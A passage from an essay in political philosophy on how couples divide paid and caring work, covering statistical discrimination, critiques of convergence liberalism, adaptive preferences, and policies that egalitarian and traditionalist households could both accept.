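Jisoo's pay falls from 81 to 70 per cent of Minho's. Then Minho's mother becomes ill, and one of them has to give up an hour of paid work a day to look after her. This would cost the couple 13.4 a day if he did it and 11.6 if she did, so they sensibly decide she should. She now earns 39 a day, just over half what he earns. Even if neither of them believes in headship, she is in a weaker position if she asks him to take over the cooking and he refuses, because they both know she would find it much harder to live alone than he would.

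Expectations about mothers, as well as money, probably affect who looks after the children. Pew Research Center's *How working parents divide family responsibilities* (2026) covers American couples in which both parents work full-time. In this survey, 52 per cent said the mother did more of the daily parenting and 10 per cent said the father did. Where the mother spent more time at work than the father, 39 per cent still said she did more of the parenting, and only 19 per cent said he did. If paid hours alone determined who looked after the children, more of these fathers should have been doing most of it. However, the survey relies on what parents say, and fathers were much more likely than mothers to say that the work was about equal.

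The Korean figures also show that the cycle can weaken. In 2014 the gap between working mothers and fathers was three hours and 16 minutes, and over the next ten years it fell by nearly half.

### The cost to other households

A couple's division of labour can also affect people outside their home. Gheaus (2023), in *Political Liberalism and the Dismantling of the Gendered Division of Labor*, argues that the gendered division of labour persists because so many people have followed it that it is rational for others to do the same. Employers contribute to this through statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average for her group.

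Suppose an employer expects 40 per cent of young mothers and 5 per cent of young fathers to leave soon after their training. Training costs 10, and a worker who stays brings in 20. The employer expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 10 = 2 by training a mother and 0.95 × 20 − 10 = 9 by training a father, so he trains the father. The sharing wife may not intend to leave, but the employer can't tell, so she loses a promotion partly because of how thousands of other couples live.

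This weakens the idea that each household can live in its own way without disadvantaging anyone else. Gheaus thinks a state could act against such discrimination on grounds of equal opportunity, without claiming that sharing is a better way to live. She accepts that many liberals do not want the state to discourage adults from traditional family lives. But she argues that adults should not teach gender norms to children, or at least to girls. She thinks parents have this duty too, though the state probably could not enforce it against them as it could against schools. The headship couple would find this duty much harder to accept than a rule for employers.

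### How objectors could block reform

Convergence, the idea that people may support the same rule for quite different reasons, looked like a promising route to agreement between the three households. Hartley and Watson (2023), in *Against Convergence Liberalism*, think it would leave women's disadvantages in place. They criticise the version that Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier developed, and their argument runs as follows:

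1. A rule that interferes with people must give each of them sufficient reason to comply, judged from their own outlook.
2. If even one person, after moderate idealisation, would rather have no rule on a subject than the proposed one, that person has a "defeater" and the rule fails.
3. The test excludes reasons based on sadism, but not the belief that God or nature gave men and women different roles.
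4. Equality for women requires particular policies: carefully designed paid leave, affordable care for children and other dependants, limits on working time, and allowances for some people with especially heavy caring duties.
5. Some people would still prefer to have none of these policies. They may think that a woman who chooses part-time work should accept the consequences, that children are an expensive taste, or that the policies would draw women away from their proper role.
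6. The policies therefore fail. Since a rule with a defeater is not even eligible for adoption, a majority could not vote for it either.

Suppose, for example, that the sharing wife, the headship husband, and a childless neighbour who thinks parents should pay for their own children consider three versions of parental leave.

| Proposal | Sharing wife | Headship husband | Childless neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
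| Leave for mothers only | Better than none | Better than none | Worse than none |
| Leave that couples divide as they like | Better than none | Better than none | Worse than none |
| Leave with some months reserved for fathers | Her favourite | Worse than none | Worse than none |

The neighbour alone defeats all three proposals. Without him, the first two would survive, but the headship husband would still defeat the third, which the sharing wife wants most. Hartley and Watson think the surviving versions might make matters worse. They cite the philosopher Gina Schouten, who points out that when couples can divide leave as they like, women usually take most of it. Employers would therefore still expect women to be away more than men.

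Generous benefits may not be enough to end inequality between men and women. In a Boston Review essay, Schouten quotes research on Denmark, which offered parents long paid leave and then subsidised childcare for most of a thirty-year period. Around 1980, Denmark's pay gap between men and women was much smaller than the American one, but by the end of the period both were between 15 and 20 per cent. This supports Hartley and Watson's claim that the details of a policy matter, but it doesn't show that reserving months of leave for fathers would work better.

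### Replies to Hartley and Watson

Gaus and Vallier agree that bad social norms can be hard to change informally and that laws can help reform them. Hartley and Watson reply that the reforming law would itself have to pass the test. Vallier argues that people can agree on some system of property, since having none would be disastrous for everyone. But the headship husband does not see the lack of a care policy as a disaster, because mothers already look after the children, as he thinks they should.

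Another reply is that people should judge policies in packages. The headship husband might accept months of leave reserved for fathers if the same package paid an allowance to mothers who stay at home. Hartley and Watson concede that this could change some people's answers, but they expect that any package everybody accepted would be minimal. A basic income might pass the test and give wives more bargaining power at home, but it would not change how employers think of mothers, and it could encourage more women to give up paid work.

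Hartley and Watson may underestimate how much people would trade, but this does not help convergence liberals much, because one person who refuses every package can block them all. *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* responds to a related objection by David Enoch, that a few objectors could defeat almost any law, by arguing that it mostly misunderstands the theory. Even if that is right, a society could keep most of its laws and still lose the few that Hartley and Watson think women need.

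Convergence liberals could also reply that Hartley and Watson want to force their own view of equality on people who reject it. Hartley and Watson accept that their view is somewhat sectarian, but say every liberal theory is, including one that excludes sadists' reasons. They think the disagreement is about how much sectarianism is acceptable. They conclude that convergence liberalism is unacceptable if treating citizens with equal respect includes protecting people who do caring work. A traditionalist who thinks headship already respects wives can reject that condition, or at least their account of what protection requires.

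The veto also protects people whom Hartley and Watson would want to protect. It lets the sharing wife defeat a tax break for couples with one earner, just as it lets the three partners defeat a ban on their household. But employers' habits and people's expectations of mothers can continue without any new law. So a test that makes laws hard to pass harms people who want to change these habits and expectations more than people who like them.

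Yudkowsky's procedure gives no individual a veto, but a minority that strongly opposed parental leave with months reserved for fathers could still block it. Strong objectors blocked the permissive rule in the same way in the earlier numerical example.

### Preferences formed under unequal conditions

Extrapolation might change what women want as well as how strongly they want it. Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for wishes that people have fitted to their limited options, as Aesop's fox does when it decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour.

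The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives more serious cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Some poor women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not think of their situation as unhealthy until a government programme informed them about it. Jayamma, a labourer in Kerala, spent much of her life carrying bricks at a kiln where only men could move up to better-paid jobs. She knew about the difference but did not protest, because she took it to be how things were.

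Extrapolation would help these women in different ways. The women in Andhra Pradesh lacked knowledge, which extrapolation supplies most easily. Jayamma already knew that the men earned more. To want something different, she might have needed to believe that a kiln could be run differently, or that she deserved the better job.

Nussbaum concludes that a just society cannot rely on people's preferences alone. It should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as good health, safety from violence, property rights and the chance to seek work on equal terms. People could then decide whether to use them. A woman who had all these capabilities could still choose a traditional marriage, just as someone with plenty of food can choose to fast. Nussbaum also argues that theories like Harsanyi's, which correct preferences for missing information, bring in moral judgements about which corrections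 to make.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference more narrowly, as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and that she might change after examining it and living in better conditions.

Khader warns outsiders not to assume that women with such preferences cannot think for themselves. A wife who lets her husband and sons eat first may believe that she matters less. She may also have worked out that she will depend on them in old age and that offending them would be dangerous. If she had a pension, she might start eating with them without changing any of her values. Khader therefore wants outsiders to discuss their suspicions with the women before acting.

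On this definition, a headship wife who is healthy, safe and financially secure probably has no adaptive preference, even if other people dislike her marriage. The third part of the definition also resembles extrapolation, since it depends on what she would want after reflection. But it depends on what she would want under better conditions too, and Yudkowsky's procedure includes those only if the imagined society in which people grow up together treats women more fairly than the present one. Someone would have to decide what that society was like.

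### Two wives after extrapolation

Imagine two headship wives, Ruth and Anna, who both say they are happy at home. An AI tells them everything relevant about their marriages, about work and about how other women live, and lets them reflect for as long as they need. Ruth still wants to be a headship wife. Anna would leave the role and train as an engineer.

An egalitarian might say that Ruth has not reflected for long enough, or that her upbringing still influences her. A traditionalist might say that Anna has absorbed a modern culture that values careers over service, and that the real Anna is the one who was happy at home. Each critic accepts the procedure only when it gives the answer they expect. If the builders kept extrapolating until Ruth gave up her role, they would be assuming that no free woman could want it, and if they stopped early enough for Anna to keep hers, they would be assuming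 that she had always really wanted it.

Nobody has evidence that settles which result would be more common. Gheaus thinks that some women and men might still specialise in caring and earning without gender norms, but that this is hard to establish. She would not object to that, because she understands feminists to object to specialisation only to the extent that norms produce it.

A society could treat both women fairly without knowing which was more typical. Hartley and Watson cite a test from Clare Chambers, who holds that a choice does not make a disadvantage fair if it leaves people worse off than those who choose differently and identifiable pressures push them towards it. Under this test, the society can respect the two wives' decision to stay at home without accepting that they should become poor as a result. A right to half the family's income would protect both. Ruth would lose nothing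 she values, unless she thinks her husband's control of the money is essential to headship. Anna might then be able to pay for her training.

### Terms both sides could call fair

Egalitarians would need more than a promise that wives could leave. A wife's work at home would have to give her a claim to income, savings and a pension. Employers would have to stop penalising individual mothers for what other mothers do. Couples would need to be able to share care without losing a lot of money, so that they do not choose traditional roles only because they are cheaper.

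Traditionalists would need to be assured that officials would not inspect their marriages or fine them. They would also want childcare money to support mothers at home as well as nurseries. And they would object if the government justified its policies by calling their way of life backward. They could more easily accept a policy that gave the sharing wife a fair chance of promotion.

These demands can conflict. Suppose the state spends 600 a month on care for each small child. If it pays only for nurseries, the headship couple get nothing. If parents can take the money as cash, the couple get the same support as everyone else, but more mothers may stay at home and employers may go on expecting them to. Gheaus acknowledges the tension between compensating women who do the caring and changing the norms that lead them to do it.

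Leave reserved for fathers raises the same problem. If the headship husband doesn't take his three months, his family loses them. He could reasonably complain that the state is paying other couples to live in a way he rejects. Giving his family the cash instead would answer his complaint, but it would also remove most of the incentive for fathers to take leave, because the policy works by making the traditional arrangement cost more. The two sides could therefore agree fairly easily to protect women who do the caring, but less easily to persuade men to do more of it.

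Both sides would also have to promise to accept what women chose once conditions had improved. If 30 per cent of wives still stayed at home when pay and leave were equal, egalitarians would have to stop treating them all as victims. If only 5 per cent did, traditionalists would have to admit that low pay had kept many of the other wives at home. But the two sides might still disagree about whether the conditions were fair. The headship couple could say that a girl whose school taught her to want a career never had a fair chance to want anything else.
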